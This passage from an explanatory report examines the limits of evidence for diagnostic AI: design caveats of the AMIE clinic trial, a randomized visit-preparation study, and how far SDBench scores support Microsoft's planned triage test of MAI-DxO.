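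The comparison is looser than the one in *Nature*, because every patient saw both AMIE and a doctor. The doctors could examine the patient, which AMIE could not. They also received AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses before the visit, though in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported not having had a chance to read this material. Working with AMIE therefore partly shaped the doctors' diagnoses, and their performance without it cannot be determined from the study.

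The final diagnoses are also less certain than the answers in SDBench. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the problem went away by itself. Their recorded diagnoses mostly reflect the judgment of doctors who may have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients, but it was also high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

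The patients were also younger than the clinic's usual patients, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English as their main language. Two others had to leave the study during the chat because the complaint in their record was not what they wanted to discuss. One asked about a matter related to pregnancy and the other about mental health. Tests that give the model a clear complaint never include such patients.

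The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). A larger experiment with real users, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 American adults a tool for preparing for doctor's visits through the Google Health app. It randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions of an agent that led them through the preparation step by step. Clinicians rated conversations with the agents as more thorough, better suited to the patient and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared for their visit. This experiment did not test diagnosis or compare the chatbots with doctors.

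Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that ran the AMIE trial. The Express Tribune reports that the system will help decide how urgently patients in the emergency waiting room need care. Its SDBench score is only indirect evidence of how well it will do this, because the benchmark's gatekeeper always answers in clinical language and the journal cases include no patients who could safely go home.
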